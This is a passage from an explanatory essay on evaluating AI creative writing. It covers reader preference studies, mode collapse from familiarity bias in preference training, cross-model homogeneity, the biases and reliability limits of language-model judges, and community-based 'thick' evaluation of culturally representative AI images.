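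Length is a more serious limitation. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that 450 words are enough to isolate the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in a longer work, but sustaining them is a separate skill. The researchers accept that models at the time could not keep a plot and its themes coherent over thousands of words, though they expected later models to do so.

Hume gives another reason to distrust short tests: he thought a critic should read a work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and some florid writing pleases at first but soon palls. A striking simile might win a comparison between two short passages, but readers would tire of similar ones on every page of a novel. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two full-length excerpts takes three or four minutes at an ordinary pace, so this rule would have excluded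 only the most careless readers.

The models date from 2024, and the result for prompting alone is the most likely to be out of date, since newer models may avoid the habits that experts disliked without fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in the revised version of their paper. More than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and they preferred the AI passages 54% of the time. That is a small lead among people who chose to take a quiz, and the passages were again short.

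General readers preferred AI writing even before these models existed. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that non-expert readers rated poems by an early version of ChatGPT above poems by famous poets for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. They suggested that the AI poems rated higher because they were simpler and so easier to understand.

### Whose preference counts as quality

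For some purposes, general readers are clearly the better judges to consult. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted to know whether AI imitations could take sales from the authors whose books trained the models, which matters in copyright law. Here the preferences of people who buy books matter more than those of 28 writers. A publisher of popular fiction would have the same reason to listen to general readers.

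If a majority can be wrong about literary quality, majority preference does not settle it. The experts have two of Hume's qualifications for a good critic, practice and comparison, and their comments suggest some delicacy. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that the experts were 25 to 35 years old and lived in the United States, and nearly all came through the same kind of programme. Their agreement may partly reflect what such programmes teach. On Windsor's revised view, they might be good judges of contemporary American literary fiction but less reliable on a Korean or Japanese novel.

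Hume also accepted that some differences of taste are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. A preference for prose that is easy to follow could be blameless in the same way. But Hume would not have called a reader's preference blameless if she liked a passage only because she hadn't read enough to recognise a stale image.

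An experiment could help separate the two cases. Hume observed that many people with a faint sense of beauty can still enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. Researchers could show general readers the experts' comments on a few pairs, then have them judge new pairs without comments. If their choices moved towards the experts', inexperience would explain part of the gap. If they learned to spot the clichés and still preferred those passages, the gap would look more like a difference in temperament. The experts should also see the general readers' comments, because the experts may have excused a confusing passage because they liked its voice.

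After fine-tuning, the choice of judges matters less, because expert and general readers both preferred the AI text. Someone who thinks machines can't write good prose could still object to the length of the excerpts or the nature of the task, but could not cite these experts' verdicts in support.

The experts found this hard to accept. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after telling them which excerpts were AI-generated. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some came to believe that the purpose of writing lies in the process and the writer's intention rather than in the quality of the text. They may be right, but that would not lower the quality of the excerpts they had chosen.

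## Originality and why trained models repeat themselves

The writing contest did not test originality. Readers compared only two excerpts at a time, so a reader who admired a model's passage could not tell whether the model produces much the same passage for everyone.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A ten-year-old who thinks up a murder mystery in which the detective is the killer shows what Boden called psychological creativity, even though novelists had the idea long ago. Only the first writer to think of the twist showed historical creativity.

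Psychological creativity is hard to apply to a language model. The model's training text probably includes many mysteries with that twist, so the twist is not new to the model the way it is to the child. Historical creativity is easier to define for a model but very hard to check.

### Why one good output says little

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways to measure the originality of a single text. One, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text consists of word sequences not found in a large collection of web pages. Film plots by people averaged 0.72 and plots by language models 0.53. But unconventional uses of everyday objects scored 0.76 and conventional ones 0.75, so the index seems to detect new wording better than new ideas.

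Another method, perplexity, measures how improbable a text is under a language model, which sounds like Boden's surprise. Perplexity was slightly higher for the models' plots than for people's, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. Lu and colleagues had crudely labelled all the human plots creative and all the models' plots uncreative, but a measure of surprise that cannot separate the two groups is still not much use as a test of originality.

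Even a perfect measure of single texts would miss repetition between them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three responses to the same request for a short story that begins "Without a goodbye". In each, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left to wonder why. Any one of them would pass as a competent opening, and a reader would notice the repetition only on reading a second.

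The same thing can happen when people write with a model's help. A 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that generative AI can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the assisted stories more alike, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Each writer has a good reason to accept the help, because the loss of variety doesn't show in any single story.

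### How a taste for the familiar narrows output

Researchers call a severe loss of variety *mode collapse*, because the model's answers collapse onto the most common one, which statisticians call the mode. Zhang and colleagues propose that human raters are partly responsible. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, then a reward model trained on their choices learns something like

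reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

The base probability is how likely the output was under the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human feedback. It is a proxy for familiarity. The number α measures how strongly raters favour familiar outputs, and it is zero if they don't.

As in the earlier example of the harbour pictures, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, and the best possible result of training is

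trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Putting the first formula into the second produces the term exp(α × log(base probability)/β), which is the same as the base probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the base probability already there gives

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Suppose a story has three possible endings of equal quality, and the base model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The quality term is the same for all three, so it cancels. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the trained probabilities.

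| | Exponent 1 (no bias) | Exponent 2 | Exponent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple reunites | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Couple parts | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Narrator turns out to be dead | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Chance that two users get the same ending | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

This can happen even if every rater thinks the endings are equally good, because a slight pull towards the familiar breaks the tie. With the harbour pictures, by contrast, output narrowed because a majority outvoted a minority.

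An unusual ending can still become the most likely one if it is sufficiently better than the others. Without the bias, the third ending becomes as likely as the first if its quality is higher by β × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92β. With an exponent of 2, its quality must be higher by twice that amount.

### Evidence for the bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more probable had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

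In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of these collections, so that result is not evidence about human preferences.

Raters' choices correlate with familiarity, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be badly organised, and a base model trained mostly on competent prose may assign it a lower probability. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. HelpSteer also consists of an assistant's answers, so the results may not apply to poetry, where people may want more surprise than they do from practical advice.

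The test supports the direction of the argument, but it also doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to produce three Elaras. In the derivation, α multiplies the log probability of a whole answer, whereas the estimate of 0.57 applies to the average per token (a word or piece of a word). For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be only 1.03.

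Another of their experiments suggests that something else contributes. They measured the variety of poems written by Tulu, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The score is 100% minus the average similarity between poems, computed by converting each poem to a vector. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. Preference training halved the remaining variety, as the theory predicts, but about 70% of the total drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Some of that earlier drop may not reflect a real loss of variety, since base models often produce text that doesn't fit the task.

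### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no retraining. The user asks for, say, five stories and the probability of each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers "tell me a story" with a stock story but answers a request for a range of stories with a range. For the prompt "Without a goodbye", the method produced a story about the last star going out and another about a DJ who collapses at his turntables.

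With the fully preference-trained Tulu model, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary request. Human raters also found the outputs more varied when they scored pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Scores rose from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems, from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes.

The probabilities added little for jokes, where asking for a list of five without them already reached 2.93, but they mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that verbalized sampling does no better than a plain request for all possible answers, and sometimes does worse. In one test on simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers within 100 attempts when the prompt asked for all of them, and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Listing answers to simple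 questions is a different task from writing poems, but the result suggests that much of verbalized sampling's benefit comes from asking for many things at once.

These methods recover variety that was already in the model. They may bring back a rarer ending, but they are not evidence that the model can invent a new one. Somebody must also choose among the five stories, and a reward model with the same bias would tend to pick Elara.

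### Repetition across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user tired of one model's stories would find different ones by switching to another company's model. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from each model, using settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They describe 25 of the models in detail.

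The researchers represented each response as a vector and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When a model answered the same request 50 times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. When the researchers asked models for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

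These similarities look extreme beside the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for responses to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because two metaphors about time share a subject, length and tone however original they are. When responses to the same request expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the share found among responses with different ideas, a much smaller gap than the first comparison suggests. A version of *Artificial Hivemind* worded differently from the one these critics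 quote describes the unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

Counting ideas avoids the problem with vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to identify what each response compared time to. Of the 2,150 responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, 90.2% mentioned a river. Only 3.3% mentioned a weaver, so one comparison was very common and the many alternatives were rare.

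Neither group knows how often people would choose the river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might produce it nearly as often as the models do. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of metaphors from online workers, but they did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the metaphors.

### Whether newer models and methods restore variety

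Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 other models for metaphors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were recent then but have since been superseded. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses about time. That is lower than 90.2%, but some of these models offered several metaphors, and among the responses that committed to one, 85.1% used a river. Across 12 topics, the average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, in line with Jiang and colleagues' findings. The pool also included older models such as GPT-4o, so the newest models could be more varied than the average suggests. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics.

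Changing the prompt to describe the model as a poet known for startling imagery had a larger effect on some measures. The vectors spread out much more, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. But the number of responses it could not classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The poet's metaphors may have differed more in wording than in ideas, and the researchers did not test their quality.

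Developers can also change the training. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. One, DivPO, keeps rare, high-quality responses when selecting training examples. Another, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, which comes close to making Boden's three conditions a training target. Its success would depend on how well software can score novelty and surprise, and the measures that Lu and colleagues tested are not encouraging.

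*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the data, output can be more or less varied than the target writing, and fine-tuning can bring it closer to the target in both cases. But the paper also reports that the pull towards conventional responses in preference training persists no matter how much preference data developers collect. If raters share a bias, collecting more ratings measures that bias more precisely without removing it.

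### Where raters disagree

An original work often divides its audience, so a reward model that favours originality would have to handle disagreement well. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, whereas most datasets have only a few per item. They compared the average human judgments with scores from 6 reward models and 4 model judges. The scores tracked these averages less closely for responses that divided the raters, and also for responses that people rated about equally good.

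Some of this drop would occur with any judge. If all the responses in a group have nearly the same average rating, small errors in the averages can reorder them, and nobody could predict the order well. Averages are also less certain when raters disagree more. The fair standard would be how well half of the raters predict the other half's ratings of the same responses. However large the drop is, when people find two stories equally good, a reward model still gives one of them a higher score, and training on that score makes the other rarer.

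### What human raters can protect

The human raters in HelpSteer tended to prefer the more predictable answer. This weakens the hope, common among people who want humans to keep judging AI writing, that human taste will protect originality. Replacing a model judge with a person would not help if the person has the same preference and sees one pair at a time. The finding doesn't support automation either, because a reward model trained on those raters' judgments learns their preference, and developers then apply that model to every output.

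The task that developers give raters may matter more than whether the raters are human. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to judge how similar two outputs were, the raters agreed well about stories and jokes (0.87 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and moderately about poems (0.54). People can evidently recognise repetition when they compare outputs, but a rater who sees only one story about Elara cannot tell whether the model repeats itself.

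## Language models as critics

A rater who compares two stories only has to say which is better, but a critic usually also notices features that other people missed and gives reasons for her verdict. Her remarks can change how they see the work. When the gallery visitor in Windsor's example mentions the disciple's oversized hand, her companion will probably look at the painting differently, even though she hasn't ranked it.

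Most research on model judges concerns ranking, because checking whether two verdicts agree is much easier than measuring whether a remark helped somebody see something in a work.

### How researchers set up a model judge

The most common method is to give the model a rubric, which lists qualities and a scale for scoring each one. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, score stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including originality, surprise and elaboration (richness of detail). When they requested all 11 scores at once, the scores were too closely correlated to distinguish a fluent but derivative story from a rough but inventive one, so they asked about each quality in a separate conversation.

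Another method is paired comparison, in which the model reads two texts and chooses the better one. It doesn't have to score each text, but its choice doesn't show whether either text is any good. A researcher can also compare each text with a reference text. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tried this with short Persian literary texts, choosing references at random from texts on the same topic. The results depended heavily on the reference, and no single reference worked well throughout.

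Modarres and colleagues also tried giving human-scored examples to the model, taking a majority vote among three models, and having three models revise their scores when given one another's. None of these methods consistently produced scores closer to people's than a good single judge did.

### Order, length and wording

When a model compares two texts, it may favour one because of its position, a known bias that Lu and colleagues mention. If a model always chooses the first text, and the better text comes first half the time, the model will be right in 50% of cases, the same as chance. Researchers can detect the bias by repeating every comparison in reverse order, because such a model will then choose the other text every time.

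Length can also mislead a judge, since a longer text has room for more detail, good or bad. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence from a collection of 1,800 pairs of texts by excluding pairs that differed greatly in length. They may not have fully succeeded, because the lengths of the English texts that people preferred had a standard deviation of about 1,802, compared with 593 for the texts they rejected. These figures would have been close if the two texts in each pair had been about equally long.

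A model's judgments can also change with the wording of the question or when the same item is repeated. Lu and colleagues asked a model whether solutions to practical problems were "conventional" and then whether they were "unconventional". For about 20% of the solutions, the two answers contradicted each other. When they gave a judge the same item three times, its verdicts were consistent in only 40% of cases. Modarres and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score texts for fluency, meaning the number of distinct ideas in a text, then paraphrased the questions and had it score the texts again. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.33.

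### Scores for human and AI writing

Tutone and colleagues gave their judge 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge did not know who had written each story. It gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities, and scored the human stories significantly lower on all 11 qualities. The 115 human raters found little difference, giving the AI stories an average of 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16. The only significant differences in their ratings were in authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher.

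The researchers call this self-preference, but Llama had not written any of the stories, so it may be a preference for a style that many models share. Translation may also have affected the comparison with people. Over 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Raters who chose to read in Italian therefore read human plots in a model's prose, which could have hidden differences in style.

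Not every language model judge favours AI writing. In the study by Lu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave film plots by people an average of 2.69 out of 5 and plots by language models 2.02. But it did badly as a filter that passed only plots scoring at least 4 for both logic and originality. It passed 3 of the 150 human plots and none of the 150 AI plots, so its accuracy in separating the two was 51%.

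The strict cut-off explains much of this failure. The two averages are about one standard deviation apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen AI plot about three times in four. The judge could therefore separate the two groups fairly well, but almost no plots reached a score of 4.

### Agreement with readers

Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's scores with people's using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of story pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Among the human-written stories, the correlation exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration, where it was 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means that the judge and the people agreed on the order of about 66% of pairs. The correlation was 0.23 for overall creativity, or agreement on about 62% of pairs, and 0.01 for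 surprise, which is no better than chance.

Kendall's figures are usually lower than those of more familiar correlation coefficients. For scores that follow bell curves, the conversion is

ordinary correlation = sin(π/2 × Kendall's correlation)

so 0.31 corresponds to about 0.47 and 0.23 to about 0.35. These are still modest, but they are closer to the results of other studies than they first appear.

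Modarres and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 Persian texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Many were single sentences, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Five graduate students scored every text from 1 to 3 on six qualities. For the human-written texts, the judges' average correlation with the students was 0.40 for originality and 0.34 for creativity, but only 0.07 for attractiveness.

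A simple count of the different words in each text, leaving out common ones such as "the", had a correlation of 0.67 with the students' scores for elaboration. On human-written texts, this count did significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall. Tutone and colleagues found more agreement on elaboration than on any other quality, and both results may partly reflect how easy it is to see detail in a text's wording.

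### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A correlation with human scores can be low because the judge is poor or because the human scores are noisy. Suppose that T is the average score a text would get from an unlimited number of similar readers, and X is its average from the few readers in a study. X differs from T by random error. The reliability of X is the share of its variation that comes from T:

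reliability = variance of T / variance of X

A perfect judge would give each text exactly T. Its correlation with X would then be

highest expected correlation = standard deviation of T / standard deviation of X = √reliability

The students' average scores for creativity had a reliability of 0.49, so even a perfect judge would be expected to reach only about 0.70.

| Quality | Reliability of students' average | Ceiling | Judges' correlation, human-written texts | Judges' correlation, AI-written texts |
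|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Emotion | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Creativity | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Attractiveness | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The real ceilings may be slightly higher, because this measure of reliability also falls when some readers give higher scores than others. Those differences don't affect the order of the texts if the same people score all of them.

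Noise in the human scores explains some, but not all, of the judges' poor results. The students' scores for originality and attractiveness were about equally reliable, yet the judges did far better on originality. Attractiveness may be easier to compare than to score. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared each text with a reference, its choices correlated with the students' preferences at 0.34 for attractiveness, but only 0.18 for creativity.

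The ceiling also depends on the number of readers. If r is the reliability of one reader's scores, the reliability of an average from k readers is

kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

A reliability of 0.49 with five readers implies that r is about 0.16. Twenty such readers would raise the ceiling to 0.89. Tutone and colleagues had only about 2.2 ratings per story, so if their raters agreed about as much as the Persian students, the ceiling would be about 0.54. A correlation of 0.35 for creativity looks much better against that ceiling than against 1, but the result for surprise would be poor whatever the ceiling.

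### Where agreement is higher

*Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how three trained evaluators and six language models rated the creativity of 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the evaluators' average, and the correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52.

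The highest agreement with human evaluators comes from a study of Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival or buying a new car. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025), trained evaluators scored greetings on language, creativity, emotion, cultural fit and content. A greeting passed if its weighted average was at least 2 out of 3. Two automatic methods agreed with the evaluators more than 70% of the time. The better one reached 80% to 87%, depending on which model had written the greetings. It used separate copies of a language model to argue for the greeting, argue against it, give a verdict and review that verdict.

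These agreement percentages are not corrected for chance. For common occasions, the evaluators passed 50% of GPT-4o's greetings and the multi-agent method passed 49%. They would therefore agree about 50% of the time by chance, and 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. For DeepSeek-V3's greetings, the pass rates were 93% and 91% respectively, which raises chance agreement to 85%, so 87% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.12.

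The method seems more useful for comparing generators. It passed 49% of greetings from GPT-4o, 59% from a small Qwen model, 76% from Baidu's Ernie 4.5 and 91% from DeepSeek-V3. The evaluators passed 50%, 58%, 88% and 93%, which puts the four models in the same order. Errors about individual greetings partly cancel out in these totals.

### Pairs without obvious faults

The pairs in *Beyond Correctness* were harder to judge. Twenty language models wrote the texts, in English and Chinese, and software removed any with serious grammatical or factual errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included if the two texts' scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

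Ying and colleagues tested how often reward models and general language models chose the text that annotators preferred. Four reward models of the usual type, which output a score directly, did so 52.7% of the time on average. Three generative reward models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and the best of them chose the preferred text in 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese pairs. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%.

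The researchers suggest that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning, but their other results make this doubtful. A generative reward model of the same size and from the same series as the best one was right only 56.8% of the time in English and 50.3% in Chinese. Among the general models, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, judged 48.1% of the English pairs correctly, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, judged 68.7% correctly. The best reward model's accuracy may come more from its training than from the reasoning step.

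The averages near 50% also hide large differences between judges. OpenAI's o3 was right about only 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below 50% to be chance. It must have consistently favoured something that the annotators marked down. The differences between genres are even larger but less reliable. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 Chinese poetry pairs.

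### Why the results differ

A judge can agree with people about faults without sharing their taste. Suppose 50 of 100 greetings are hopeless and 50 are competent, and human evaluators reject all the hopeless ones and pass 35 of the competent ones. A judge that rejects every hopeless greeting and passes every competent one agrees with them 85% of the time, although it doesn't distinguish the competent greetings they liked from those they didn't. If researchers removed the hopeless greetings first, agreement would fall to 70% and kappa would be 0.

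This could explain much of the gap between the greetings and the matched pairs, though the studies also used different judges and scoring methods. Writing a greeting is a narrow task, and 30% of the score was for language quality, which a model can assess fairly easily. Whether a story is surprising depends more on what the reader expected.

The human raters also differed. Tutone and colleagues recruited a mix of academics, students and people from other professions. Trained evaluators who apply a shared rubric are likely to agree more with one another, and perhaps with a model that follows the same rubric. Expert and general readers had opposite preferences in the contest between writers and prompted models, so no single judge could have agreed with both groups.

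Human reviewers and models sometimes judge from different material. Lu and colleagues compared a model's scores for the contribution of scientific papers with those of conference reviewers and found a correlation of 0.159; their best model reached 0.234. The model saw only the papers' introductions, while reviewers normally have the whole paper, so some of this disagreement is weak evidence about the model's judgement. Neither figure applies to creative writing.

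Better models may also change the results. Most of the models used as judges date from 2025 or earlier, and Lyu and colleagues mainly used companies' smaller, cheaper models.

### Whether a judge's reasons explain its scores

When a model's explanation for a low score is that a story's ending is stale, the explanation alone doesn't show that the ending lowered the score. Tutone and colleagues required their judge to justify each score in up to 30 words and to quote a short excerpt, but their prompt put the score first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the justification could not have influenced the score.

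The arguments a language model reads before giving a verdict can strongly affect that verdict, even when they are completely one-sided. Wei and colleagues tested their multi-agent method on 2,000 greetings, half of which they classed as good because users had often clicked on and copied them. The full method classified 87.6% correctly. Without the agent that argued for each greeting, it rated only about 75 greetings good. When they restored that agent and removed the one that argued against each greeting, it rated all but one good.

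A model's explanation can also include reasons unrelated to the work. In one case that Lu and colleagues describe, Claude lowered its scores for a research paper's soundness, contribution and overall quality after noting that the conference accepted only 30% of submissions. An acceptance rate is no evidence of whether a paper is sound, though they count the change as useful self-correction.

The explanation may omit other influences entirely. If changing "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question changes the verdict, an explanation that covers only the solution's features leaves out part of the cause.

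Lyu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They first asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards people use to judge creativity. On average, the models endorsed 17 of them and gave little weight to a well-known brand, mass-market appeal or being fashionable. The researchers then added one sentence of such background information, for example about the brand's prestige, to descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Overall, the added sentences raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points and the models' ratings by a statistically insignificant 0.01.

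In this case, the models' scores matched the standards given in their answers. Reputation did not affect the scores, which could be an advantage in screening research proposals, where an applicant's prestige should not count. But the researchers had asked about creativity in general, not about the reasons for particular scores. It is also easier to confirm that a brand has no effect on a model's scores than that a stale ending lowered one of them. Lyu and colleagues accept that the standards in a model's answers may not be the ones that guide its judgements.

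A remark can be useful even if it didn't affect the score, because a viewer like Ana can check it against the work. A developer who collects only the ratings has no remarks to check.

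## Cultural meaning and who can read it

Ana can check a remark about a figure in a blurred photograph by looking at the photograph again. To check a remark that an Acehnese bride is wearing a Balinese headdress, she would also need to know what people wear at weddings in Aceh. She could confirm the mistake from reference photographs and still not know how much it would matter to the bride's family.

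### Thin and thick description

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a wink to distinguish thin description from thick description. A thin description records that somebody closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the person meant by it. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later argued that people who study other cultures need thick description. The same eyelid movement could be a conspiratorial signal, a flirtation, a parody of a wink or a rehearsal for one, and an observer has to know the social setting to tell which.

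*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI-generated pictures. One prompt in the study was for a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. Checking that the building is the right mosque is thin evaluation, and software could do it by comparing the picture with photographs. In thick evaluation, members of a community describe what an image means to them. Here, they might discuss what the choice of women, clothes and setting conveys about Punjabi women.

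### Workshops in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka

Qadri and colleagues recruited 37 people, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local landmark or event, and a researcher generated the pictures. The participants commented individually on whether each picture represented their culture well. The researchers left "good" and "representation" undefined so that people could use their own standards. The participants then compared their views in four-hour workshops.

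Some of their complaints were about accuracy. Sri Lankan participants could say that a picture of the Lotus Tower was wrong because there is only one Lotus Tower and it has a particular shape. Qadri and colleagues group the other complaints under four headings:

- *Missingness* is the absence of things people expect. One Sri Lankan participant noticed that no picture showed a beach, although the country is an island.
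- *Specificity* is whether details belong to the right region or group. Indian participants looked at whether a sari was typical of a particular region or of "mainstream India".
- *Coherence* is whether the parts of a scene belong together.
- *Connotation* is what a picture suggests beyond what it shows.

Pakistani and Indian participants gave clear examples of incoherence. One picture showed women at a press club wearing jewellery and looking as if they had come for a picnic, but a Pakistani participant said that women go there to protest. Another showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, which an Indian participant said is never done. Software that checked only for women, jewellery, boats and buildings would find nothing wrong with either picture.

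These examples also show that thick judgements involve facts as well as opinions. Whether people go boating at gurdwaras is a factual question, though a stranger would be unlikely to think of asking it.

The complaint about connotation applied to the pictures as a set, since each could be accurate on its own. A Pakistani participant objected that every man shown had a beard. Many Pakistani men do have beards, but a set in which every man has one repeats a Western stereotype. As with the stories about Elara, a rater who saw one picture at a time would miss the problem.

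Participants could not always give reasons for their verdicts. Some said only that a picture had a certain "vibe" or "energy". Sibley would have expected this, but it makes such judgements hard to turn into instructions for a machine.

### Stereotypes in eight countries

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, planned a benchmark that would check pictures against a long list of cultural elements. In workshops with 34 people from many countries, participants with expertise in cultural studies warned them against a universal benchmark. So they used the list only to choose prompts, and had small groups judge pictures of their own cultures.

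A research team gave Google's Gemini 13 prompts for each of eight countries, such as a request for a picture of a birthday party there. They ran each prompt three times, producing 312 pictures. A team member from each country first wrote down what the pictures should and should not include. That person and two or three others from the same culture then rated and discussed the pictures.

The groups saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. Pictures of Irish birthday parties, for instance, included shamrocks and leprechaun hats. Reactions to the stereotypes varied widely. The Swiss group found a stereotype in every picture but considered none demeaning, because they matched an idealised image that Switzerland promotes, partly to attract tourists. The Ugandan group considered 60% of its pictures demeaning. These showed rural poverty even when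 the prompt specified Kampala, the capital, and one participant feared that they would put tourists off.

A program that detected stereotypes perfectly would therefore have given the Swiss pictures the worst possible result, although nobody in the Swiss group found them demeaning. To predict offence, it would also need information about how outsiders usually portray each country and what people there think of that portrayal.

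Kiden and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Averaged over seven questions, alpha ranged from -0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani group. These figures are rough because each group had only three or four raters and 39 pictures. The Pakistani group consisted of women of similar ages, whereas the Nigerian group included two men and a woman who disagreed about whether at least one picture was demeaning. High agreement may therefore mean only that a panel's members are similar, and a developer who selected panels for agreement would tend to make them less diverse.

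Some of the disagreement reflected differences in knowledge. One picture of a person in Switzerland showed lederhosen, which belong to Bavaria in southern Germany. Two French-speaking Swiss participants rated the picture coherent or mostly coherent, while the only German-speaking member of the group gave it the lowest score. An average of the three ratings would have hidden the mistake she noticed.

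### Automatic metrics and unstated expectations

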